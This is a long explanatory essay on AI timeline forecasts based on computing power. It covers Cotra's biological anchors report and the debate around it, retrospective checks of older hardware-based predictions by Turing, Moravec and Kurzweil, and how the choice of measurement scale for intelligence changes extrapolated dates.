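Cotra started the lifetime figure at 10^24 FLOP and raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing systems learn slowly. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if that much computing, or a few hundred times more, could transform the economy, some company would probably have bought it already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23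 FLOP and gave less weight to the range from there to 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28 and counted against the hypothesis as a whole.

The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution searched through genomes, from which brains grow, rather than through all possible brains. A human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, and perhaps researchers could search an equally small space. Cotra doubted this and checked the idea by considering mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the anchor were right, about $2 million of computing should have been enough to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

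To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she multiplied three rough numbers: about 10^21 creatures alive at any one time, 10^4 FLOP/s per creature (about as much as a nematode worm computes), and 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 FLOP. Human ancestors with large brains hardly affect the total because there were so few of them for so short a time.

Cotra then assumed that, as methods improved, these requirements would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and eventually reach a floor. She compared them with the largest training run that anyone would pay for, which she set at $1 billion in 2025, with each dollar buying 4 × 10^17 FLOP. She assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years.

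The hardware half of her forecast was very accurate. Her figures for 2025 multiply to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 5 × 10^26 that training Grok 4 took that year.

For each year, Cotra calculated the probability that the affordable amount of computation would exceed the required amount. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review of the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

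### The objection that brains and machines use computing differently

Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in an essay written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. His central argument is an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy in entirely different ways. He argues that they also use computing in entirely different ways, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns operations into thought.

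Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Good graphs exist only for the first of these. He compares the forecasters to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

He also thought that estimates of the computing needed for a mind are predictably too high when they are based on today's methods. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A machine that performs a billion steps in sequence can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a sequential one. By his figures, the brain's hardware is also about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. A mind should therefore be possible with less computing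 than a brain uses, and since knowledge accumulates, researchers will keep finding methods that need less computing.

Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that they would steadily halve the computing required, but Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to represent them. At her rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any achievement of 2021 with 50 times the computing. He found this absurd because nobody in 2006 could train a network of many layers at all. New methods often make possible what no affordable amount of computing could have done before, which a multiplier cannot represent.

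Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents in the essay point out a tension in his position. If the biological estimate is irrelevant, they argue, it cannot also be predictably too late, because calling it too late means accepting that it sets some sort of upper limit. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says that the estimate tells us very little about the date, and that he has other reasons for expecting AI sooner.

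### Replies to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that much of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the arrival date. Cotra gave about a 90% probability that transformative AI would take no more computation than evolution used. If that is right, the year in which developers can afford that much computation, 10^41 FLOP, is a loose but informative upper limit, even if nobody expects them to build the system that way.

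The limit of 10^41 may be too low, because it covers the nervous systems of evolving animals but not the world they lived in. If repeating evolution required a realistic environment, simulating that environment could take far more computation than simulating the nervous systems. Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt, that Cotra's brain-sized networks might not work no matter how much computing power they were given. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3.

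In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the most direct defence of forecasting from computing power. He treats AI progress as the product of computing, human research and time. Over the history of the field, computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He argued that the factor that has grown most is the best candidate for explaining the progress, so computing deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Shulman added that much software progress consists of learning to exploit new hardware, and he cited experiments that run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

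Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI theory, objected to one of his steps. She argued that knowledge grows even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people keep making discoveries. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let the search methods of early chess programs match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, or let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3.

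Another commenter, Mark Xu, proposed a model that fits both sides' evidence. Each method improves with extra computing up to a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. New methods matter mainly because their range extends further. On small machines, old and new methods perform about equally well, so researchers have little reason to find the new ones until the hardware is there. Under this model, Yudkowsky's test with the techniques of 2006 fails as he expected, but overall progress still follows computing power. Kosoy replied that this requires the relation between computing and performance to stay smooth across very different methods, and she saw no reason to expect that. She granted that the model could justify a biological estimate as an upper limit. If the brain uses the best method people can discover, machines will match it at equal computing, and if it uses a worse one,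 they will match it sooner. That would not support Cotra's neural network anchors, which receive most of the weight in her forecast and assume that the methods of 2020 keep working at brain scale.

The engineer Jacob Cannell agreed with Shulman about hardware but disputed the biology. He holds that brains already operate close to the physical limits for practical computers, so chips cannot far surpass them and most of the remaining uncertainty is about software. Arguably, deep learning also partly copies the brain, which would make the two ways of using computing more alike than Yudkowsky supposes. How much we can learn about a machine from a brain depends on how similar their methods are. Nobody knew how similar they would be in 1988. The answer is less uncertain now that the leading systems are large networks that learn from experience, though they need far more experience than a child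 does.

Several commenters also thought the essay was unfair to Moravec in saying that he predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, who was one of Cotra's advisers, quoted *Mind Children* to show that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power by about then, and a $1,000 machine to have it only by 2030. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that, at least in Moravec's later writing, cheap hardware allows the research to start, and the results come later. On this reading, the formula gives the date when a serious attempt becomes affordable.

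### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 forecasters had enough data to check Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025, largely from Epoch AI's data. Crox was assessing a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. But most of Crox's corrections also apply to Cotra's model.

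Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close. She made a small error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs, and a large one in how fast better methods reduce the computing needed. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Crox's figure is 200%, a factor of 3 instead of 1.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three other estimates of about the same size, with the required computing halving every six to eight months. Physical computing grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, so with Crox's figure, effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows by a factor of 10.7 a year.

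A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows how much each error matters. It starts from her figure for the largest training run of 2025, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and uses the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, as the compute required with 2020 methods.

| Assumptions | Requirement by 2025 (FLOP) | Growth of effective compute per year | Year of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's spending and prices, methods improving 1.3× a year | 8 × 10^33 | 2.4× | 2044 |
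| The same, with methods improving 3× a year | 1.2 × 10^32 | 5.6× | 2032 |
| Crox's figures throughout | 1.2 × 10^32 | 10.7× | 2030 |

Correcting the one parameter brings the date forward by twelve years, and correcting everything else brings it forward by only two more. This version leaves out Cotra's cap on spending, which would begin to matter around 2040 and delay the first of these dates by a couple of years. Her published median was later still because it averages over all the anchors, including some that require a very large amount of computation.

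Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4. The post also uses 3.6 for the actual growth of physical computing, so comparing 3.6 with 10.7 may understate how far off Cotra was.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. She relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3 times a year. She reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores, and that nobody could yet measure progress on a system that didn't exist.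 On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for roughly a third of the gap between her figure and Crox's factor of 3, and the study accounts for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy and researchers had already found most of the savings there, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer figures. Alexander thinks this vindicates the method, since many forecasters now expect a similar date. But agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than the actual arrival of human-level AI would be, particularly when those forecasters look at the same trends. The checks so far concern how fast computing has grown and methods have improved. Nobody has yet tested the threshold, which is the part Yudkowsky attacked.

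Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if one drops all the anchors except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the anchors that require very little computing power and those that require a great deal roughly cancel out. The result therefore depends little on Cotra's choice of weights, but an error that affects every brain-sized estimate at once would still change it. Alexander also thinks that events have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and have not yet transformed the economy. That does not quite follow, because Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each piece of feedback in training, and a model that learned from short episodes may still manage long tasks. Cotra gave this kind of carry-over as one reason a short horizon might be enough.

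Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* describes a problem that David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, found in the step from brains to machines. Cotra had estimated how far human designs lag behind nature partly from analogies, such as comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons contain almost no information about the AI methods of 2020, since they would have produced nearly the same gap in 2000 or 2040, when AI methods would need very different amounts of computing. Schneider-Joseph gives the gap as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's calculation of model size uses one. Even one order of magnitude matters, because a model that needs ten times as much computing to run needs about a hundred times as much to train.

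Yudkowsky was wrong that GPT models would soon stop improving. According to the retrospective, no new paradigm had displaced deep learning by 2026, and larger training runs had mostly kept producing predictable gains. The clearest break came around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computing before they answer. Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right that Cotra's median was too late. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better well before 2050, and so far deep learning has been succeeding.

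The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed earlier how few of the model's parts affected its answer. He thought the forecast mostly restated Moore's law, and mentioned that the estimate for better methods was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for entering the halving times as single numbers. She had given the threshold a range of more than ten orders of magnitude, but an error in a rate grows with every year of the forecast, and her probabilities made little allowance for such an error. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

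## How earlier forecasts based on hardware turned out

Most of the dates Cotra thought likely are still in the future, so we can only partly check her forecast. Older forecasts have had longer to succeed or fail. Most of them predict both when computers will reach a certain power or size and when machines will be able to do what people do. Readers tend to remember only one date, so it helps to check the two predictions separately.

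### Hardware dates and capability dates

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest such forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10^9 bits of storage to imitate a person. After five minutes of questions, he predicted, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a person. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, but Turing thought the imitation would need much less, and he considered programming the main problem.

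Turing was right about the hardware. A home computer in 2000 had roughly 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of memory. Programs that could pass his short conversation test came about 25 years later than he predicted, and the large language models that now pass such tests take up thousands of times as much storage.

The table compares Turing's forecast with those of Moravec, Vinge, Eder and Bostrom, and with two by Kurzweil, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

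| Forecast | Hardware claim | Capability claim | Hardware by 2026 | Capability by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of storage by about 2000 | Passes for human in five-minute conversations by about 2000 | On time | About 25 years late |
| Moravec, 1977–78 | A million times the power of an AI laboratory's computer, for $1 million, by about 1988 | Thinks as well as a person by about 1988, if software keeps pace | About 15 years late | Missed |
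| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Human equivalence by about 2028 | Early at both prices | Date still ahead |
| Vinge, 1993 | Parity with the brain between 2002 and 2032 (an estimate he quoted) | Greater than human intelligence by 2023 | Within the range | Missed, though he allowed until 2030 |
| Eder, 1994 | A million times the power of 1994 computers by about 2034 | None stated separately | Early | Nothing to check |
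| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second in home computers before 2030 | Human intellect by about 2040 | Early, if graphics chips count | Date still ahead |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, perhaps by 2004 and probably before 2025 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | On time | Date still ahead |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Passes the Turing test by 2029 | Missed | Short tests passed early, stricter ones open |
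| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second in supercomputers by about 2010 and in personal computers by about 2020 | Passes the Turing test by 2029 | About a year late, then missed | As above |

Six of the nine hardware claims came true on time or early, while all three capability claims whose dates have passed were wrong. The hardware score is generous because the forecasters used different units (instructions, calculations, arithmetic operations) and the table treats them as equal. For example, a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2025 can do more than 10^14 low-precision operations a second, but only when thousands of them run in parallel. The ordinary processor in the same computer is far slower.

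Several of these forecasters predicted a computer as powerful as a brain, but did not predict that it would be able to think immediately. Eder mentioned only computing power. Moravec's 1998 paper predicts sufficient hardware in home computers before 2030, but his *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities, which leaves at least ten years for the remaining work. Bostrom devoted part of his paper to software, which he expected researchers to develop by copying how the brain learns.

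Kurzweil's 1999 forecast went wrong in the opposite way from the others. It overestimated hardware progress, but its date for the Turing test looks reasonable. Even an H100, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, runs at only about a tenth of the speed he expected from a $1,000 device by 2020. Machines nevertheless passed short versions of the Turing test earlier than he predicted. He has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a much harder version by 2029, in which each judge has two hours per interview.

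### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec made more of these forecasts than anyone else in the table, and he recorded how they changed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) puts his original threshold at about 10^12 operations per second. By the end of the 1970s, he had postponed the date to about twenty years ahead, on a supercomputer. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted humanlike performance within forty years in both his 1988 and 1998 books, first on a $10,000 personal computer and then on a $1,000 one. His expected date moved from about 1988 to about 2038 over twenty years of writing.

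Part of that 50-year slip came from changes in what he was predicting. He raised the threshold a hundredfold, to 10^14, and lowered the assumed price of the machine a thousandfold. At the rate he used in the 1970s, a factor of ten every five years, those changes add 25 years, and the other 25 are real delay.

Part of that delay came from a poor starting estimate. In the 1978 essay, Moravec wrote that $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, which ran at just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). But according to his 1998 paper, a low-end personal computer with 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990. After 1990, prices fell about as fast as he had hoped. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, or 10^12 for about $600,000. Computing per dollar had therefore doubled roughly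 every sixteen months since 1990. The same cluster met the 1988 book's target for a $10 million supercomputer six years early.

Moravec's early forecasts also assumed that somebody would buy the machines for AI. He recalls imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, although the figure in his 1978 essay is a million. No such programme followed. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's account the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A computer of that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of that decade and $1,000 in 1990. The power available to each program only then started to rise, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

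For those thirty years, anyone who forecast AI from the general hardware trend was extrapolating the wrong series. Premise 4, that someone devotes the computing power to AI, was false for most of the field's early history.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

A handful of famous forecasts may not be typical. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, had gathered the predictions from the literature.

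Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if they gave one. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. These two kinds of forecast were about equally common, so the errors may roughly cancel in the averages, but an individual entry can be a date for something other than human-level AI.

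The predicted dates varied widely, and two predictions were often fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A forecaster who names a date twenty years away can claim that the work matters now with little risk of being held to the date.

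Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the joke that experts always predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the expected death, so the joke has little support.

They concluded that experts show no visible skill at predicting when AI will arrive, which fits earlier research on expert judgement. Experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of AI get almost no such feedback. But the data can't fully establish this conclusion. The wide disagreement shows that most of the experts must be wrong, but some of them may still know more than the others. The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because only forecasts with fairly early dates could have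 failed by 2012.

AI Impacts later sorted the same dataset into different groups and found that futurists and researchers working specifically on general AI expected human-level AI earlier than other AI researchers did. This conflicts with the impression that all kinds of predictor make similar forecasts, but nobody can yet say which group is more accurate.

### Steady work, insight and imagined histories

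Armstrong and Sotala object that "Moore's law hence AI" treats AI as a product of steady work, which they call "grind", without showing that no new insight is needed. People forecast steady work fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative effort, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date, because studios have made many games before. Mathematicians, by contrast, rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, although they know exactly what the proof has to show. If AI depends on missing ideas, AI forecasters are worse off than the mathematicians, because they don't even know what those ideas are.

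Armstrong and Sotala think that predictions based on whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it in detail) are among the few that make a convincing case that steady work is enough to reach human-level AI. Moravec, who was McCarthy's student, recalls him saying that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than bigger machines, and joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec answered that a growing computer would be the place to develop the algorithms.

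The distinction is less sharp in practice, because faster machines also help researchers find and test ideas. This makes insights come sooner, but it doesn't make their dates predictable.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a test, called a counterfactual resiliency check, for trends whose causes nobody fully understands. The test asks whether the trend would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently. If plausible changes would have broken it, then either the trend is fragile or its defenders must deny that those changes were possible.

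Moore's law holds up well when we imagine alternative histories. It is hard to think of one in which technological civilisation carried on for the last fifty years but computing didn't grow exponentially. The trend survived changes from one kind of component to another, so no single invention seems essential. But the law may rest on an unstated assumption of a market economy, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

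Kurzweil's more ambitious law of accelerating returns explains biological evolution, the history of technology and the growth of computing as a single accelerating process. As stated, it conflicts with much of ordinary biology and history. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have ended the European nations before the Renaissance. Societies can also lose technology when their population shrinks or becomes isolated. Armstrong and colleagues therefore treat the law as a literary device, although they think its narrower claim about computing holds up.

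The test relies on the user's sense of which histories are plausible, and its inventors offer it as a way to find disagreements rather than to settle them. A trend that would have held under many different histories can still run into a physical or financial limit later.

AI could have arrived later even if hardware had followed the same trend. Suppose that few researchers had returned to neural networks in the 2010s. Chips would probably have kept improving for some time, because people bought them for phones, games and office work, but language models could easily have come ten years later.

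### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil is unusual in having published many predictions with near dates. A chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described 2009 in detail, and Armstrong and colleagues used it to measure his accuracy. They divided the chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each assessed statements in a random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and were told to consider whether it would have helped someone planning ahead in 1999.

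| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true in about 42% of their 531 assessments, or 48% if we leave out the ones they couldn't classify. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the data, but averaging each person's results first changes the percentages by only about one point. A separate group on a volunteering website was harsher and judged 57% false or weakly false. That exercise was neither blind nor random, so it deserves less weight.

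Kurzweil's own reviews rated his predictions 94% correct in one count (102 of 108) and 86% in another (127 of 147). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of continuing exponential growth is worth more than his personal judgement, because someone who scores himself that generously is not learning much from his mistakes. They find 42% impressive, since many of the predictions were specific, such as that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a brain. But nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to make comparable predictions, so we don't know what a good score would be. The predictions were also mostly about gadgets and their uses ten years ahead, so success there is weak evidence about a date for human-level AI thirty years ahead.

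### What a correct date would prove

One of these dates may turn out to be correct, but that alone would prove little, because people have made so many predictions. Of the 95 dated predictions, 88 fell before 2100. If those 88 were spread evenly over a century, four or five would fall in any five-year period, so several people could claim success whenever human-level AI arrived. The dates are in fact clustered, so even more people could claim success if it arrived in a popular period.

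A forecaster can also reach the right date from wrong premises. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI needs a millionfold increase in computing power, or about twenty doublings, and that computing power doubles every eighteen months. They would predict human-level AI in thirty years. If it really needs a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, but computing power doubles every year, it would also take thirty years. The forecaster would get the year right despite underestimating the required increase by a factor of a thousand and underestimating how fast computing power grows.

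Moravec's intermediate predictions are better evidence. In the preface to his 1998 book, he expected four generations of robots, about ten years apart. The first would have the spatial sense of a lizard, the second the adaptability of a mouse, the third the imagination of a monkey and the fourth the reasoning of a human. He got this schedule by matching each animal's brain to the rising power of computers. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that person-sized machines would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010.

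Small vacuum robots reached homes by 2005, as Moravec had hoped, but the general household robot he forecast for 2010 did not. Programs that write essays and prove theorems arrived in the 2020s, when he had expected machines comparable to a mouse or a monkey. If human-level AI comes in 2040, his final date will be right, but progress has already departed from the sequence he predicted. He wrote himself that his timetable was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

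### Forecasters who ignored hardware

Forecasts based on hardware look better when compared with other forecasts from the same period. In 1955 McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, in which ten people would work for two months on language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. One of them had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, about one fourteen-thousandth of what Turing had thought necessary five years earlier. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They also say that the proposal was careful and came from the best experts available, so an observer at the time would have had good reason to believe it.

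At the other extreme, by Moravec's account, many experienced AI researchers in the 1990s thought human-level machines were centuries away, because they were extrapolating from decades of poor results in AI. Moravec argued that progress had been slow mostly because researchers had spent thirty years using 1-MIPS computers, and that it would speed up now that they were getting faster ones. Programs for reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles were already improving as he wrote. On this question he has clearly done better than those researchers.

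Thinking about hardware also led him to a good guess about how machines would be trained. He observed in the 1998 paper that small programs worked best when people wrote them by hand, while larger ones had so many settings that learning from examples worked better. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors, then copy the results into every machine. Companies now build and distribute language models in a similar way, though he greatly underestimated how much training would be involved.

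This comparison is still not a fair test, because Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts and did not score hardware-based predictions separately. The case therefore rests on a few well-known people. Moravec's own ten-year forecast from the 1970s failed as clearly as the Dartmouth proposal did. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, without considering hardware, correctly warned that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that the field's early successes would give way to disappointment. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. He judged what would be difficult better than most experts did, but his warnings gave no way to tell when the difficulties would end. Hardware at least gave forecasters a reason to expect human-level AI to take decades, rather than a summer or several centuries.

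## Relative and absolute comparisons of intelligence

Anyone who uses doublings of computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive needs some way to compare machines with people. We can say exactly what it means to double computing power because it has a unit, but intelligence has no such unit.

"This program plays better chess than the world champion" is a relative claim, because it only ranks two players. "This program can translate a contract without errors" is an absolute claim, because its truth doesn't depend on how well anyone else translates. "This model is twice as intelligent as the last one" is a much stronger claim, because it assumes that intelligence is a quantity that we can multiply.

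### Order, differences and multiples

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The places in a race, for example, show who won but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, which have a different ratio. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the lower one would have to rise by about 3.5% to reach the higher.

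IQ is closer to an ordinal scale than to the interval scale it resembles. In the classical method, test makers rank people by their scores, then spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 150 therefore doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than average. If the test makers had set the average at 0, the same person would seem infinitely more intelligent than average. The spacing between IQ scores also comes from the bell curve. Someone who gains 15 points overtakes about 34% of the population if they start at 85, but about 2% if they start at 130. Nobody has measured whether these gains are equal amounts of intelligence.

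We need at least an interval scale to say that AI is halfway to human level or that progress is slowing down, and a ratio scale to say that one model is twice as intelligent as another.

### Chess ratings and their exponential twin

Chess has one of the best numerical scales for any mental skill. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

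expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player whose rating is 100 higher than the opponent's should score 64% of the available points, and one whose rating is 400 higher should score 91%, or ten points for every one the opponent gets. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would not change any predictions, so the scale has no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

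The computer scientist Ed Felten had plotted the ratings of chess programs over several decades and found a remarkably straight line, although the computers had become exponentially faster. Some readers objected that steady gains in Elo really amount to exponential improvement. Felten answered them in 2018, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, by showing that the mathematics allows both descriptions. If we define a player's strength as 10^(rating ÷ 400), the formula becomes

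expected score of A = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Felten calls this second scale ExpElo. It gives exactly the same prediction for every game as Elo, but uses the ratio between two players' ratings instead of the difference. Elo ratings of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 become ExpElo ratings of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is a straight line in Elo. In ExpElo, their strength grew by a third every year, doubling about every 2.4 years. Any growing measure allows this choice of scale, because exponentiating a straight line gives an exponential curve, and taking the logarithm of that curve gives the line again.

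Felten thought Elo was the more natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials had adopted it long before this debate began, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This argument from custom is fairly weak, because the Federation could define the same classes in ExpElo, with each starting at 3.2 times the strength of the one below.

A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected to both scales. He argued that we can only rank players by skill, so any numbers we assign to them are arbitrary, and so is the growth rate of those numbers. Felten accepted that this was "arguably correct for chess", but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition program gets wrong. However, an error rate can be just as ambiguous. A program that goes from 2% errors to 1% has halved its mistakes, but its accuracy has risen only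 from 98% to 99%. Another commenter asked whether a classmate who gets 75% on a maths test is 50% better at maths than someone who gets 50%, and what that would mean.

Liedes overstates the point slightly, because chess ratings do give more than a ranking. ExpElo even has a true zero, a player who loses to everyone, and doubling a player's ExpElo doubles their odds against any opponent. So "twice as strong" has an exact meaning for winning games, but not for understanding chess. The best programs no longer lose to people, which would make their odds infinite, but few players would call them infinitely better at chess, since they win largely because people eventually make a mistake and the programs don't.

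Neither scale has an upper limit, but chess skill does, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten imagines a program that makes a wrong move 1% of the time in games of fifty moves. It would play about half its games without an error and would do as well as a perfect opponent in those, so it would score at least 25% overall. That puts it no more than about 200 points below perfect play. Felten used research by Ken Regan to put perfect play at about 3,600, the program Stockfish at 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. One commenter, an International Master in correspondence chess, doubted that programs were so close to the limit, since AlphaZero had just beaten the best of them with a new style of play. Wherever the limit is, anyone who extends the straight line far enough will predict ratings that no player can reach.

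### How the choice of scale changes a date

Suppose an AI system scores 10 on some test in year 0, a better one scores 20 in year 5, and people score 80. The two AI scores fit both a rise of 2 points a year and a doubling every five years. Machines will reach the human score in year 35 if the first pattern continues, or in year 15 if the second does.

We can get either date, and many others, by changing the scale on which we draw a straight line. Each row of this table uses the same two results and keeps all scores in the same order.

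| Scale | Year 0 | Year 5 | People | Date from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the score | 100 | 400 | 6,400 | Year 105 |
| Score | 10 | 20 | 80 | Year 35 |
| Square root of the score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | Year 22 |
| Number of doublings above 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Year 15 |
| −100 ÷ score | −10 | −5 | −1.25 | Year 9 |

The choice of scale doesn't affect when machines match people. If people score 80 and a system reaches 80 in year 20, it matches them in year 20 on every scale, because rescaling preserves the order of the scores and being as good as people depends only on that order. But the choice of scale can change an extrapolated date, which also depends on the size of the steps between scores.

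Even a leap to infinity can result from the choice of scale. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) supposes that chess programs improve steadily, so that the best one at time t has intelligence t, and that perfect play is 1. On this scale, nothing dramatic happens as t approaches 1. But if we measure the same programs by 1 ÷ (1 − intelligence), their scores go to infinity in a finite time. Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, finds the original scale more plausible because an extra 0.001 on it always seems like a small improvement. He admits that such arguments are not easy to make rigorous.

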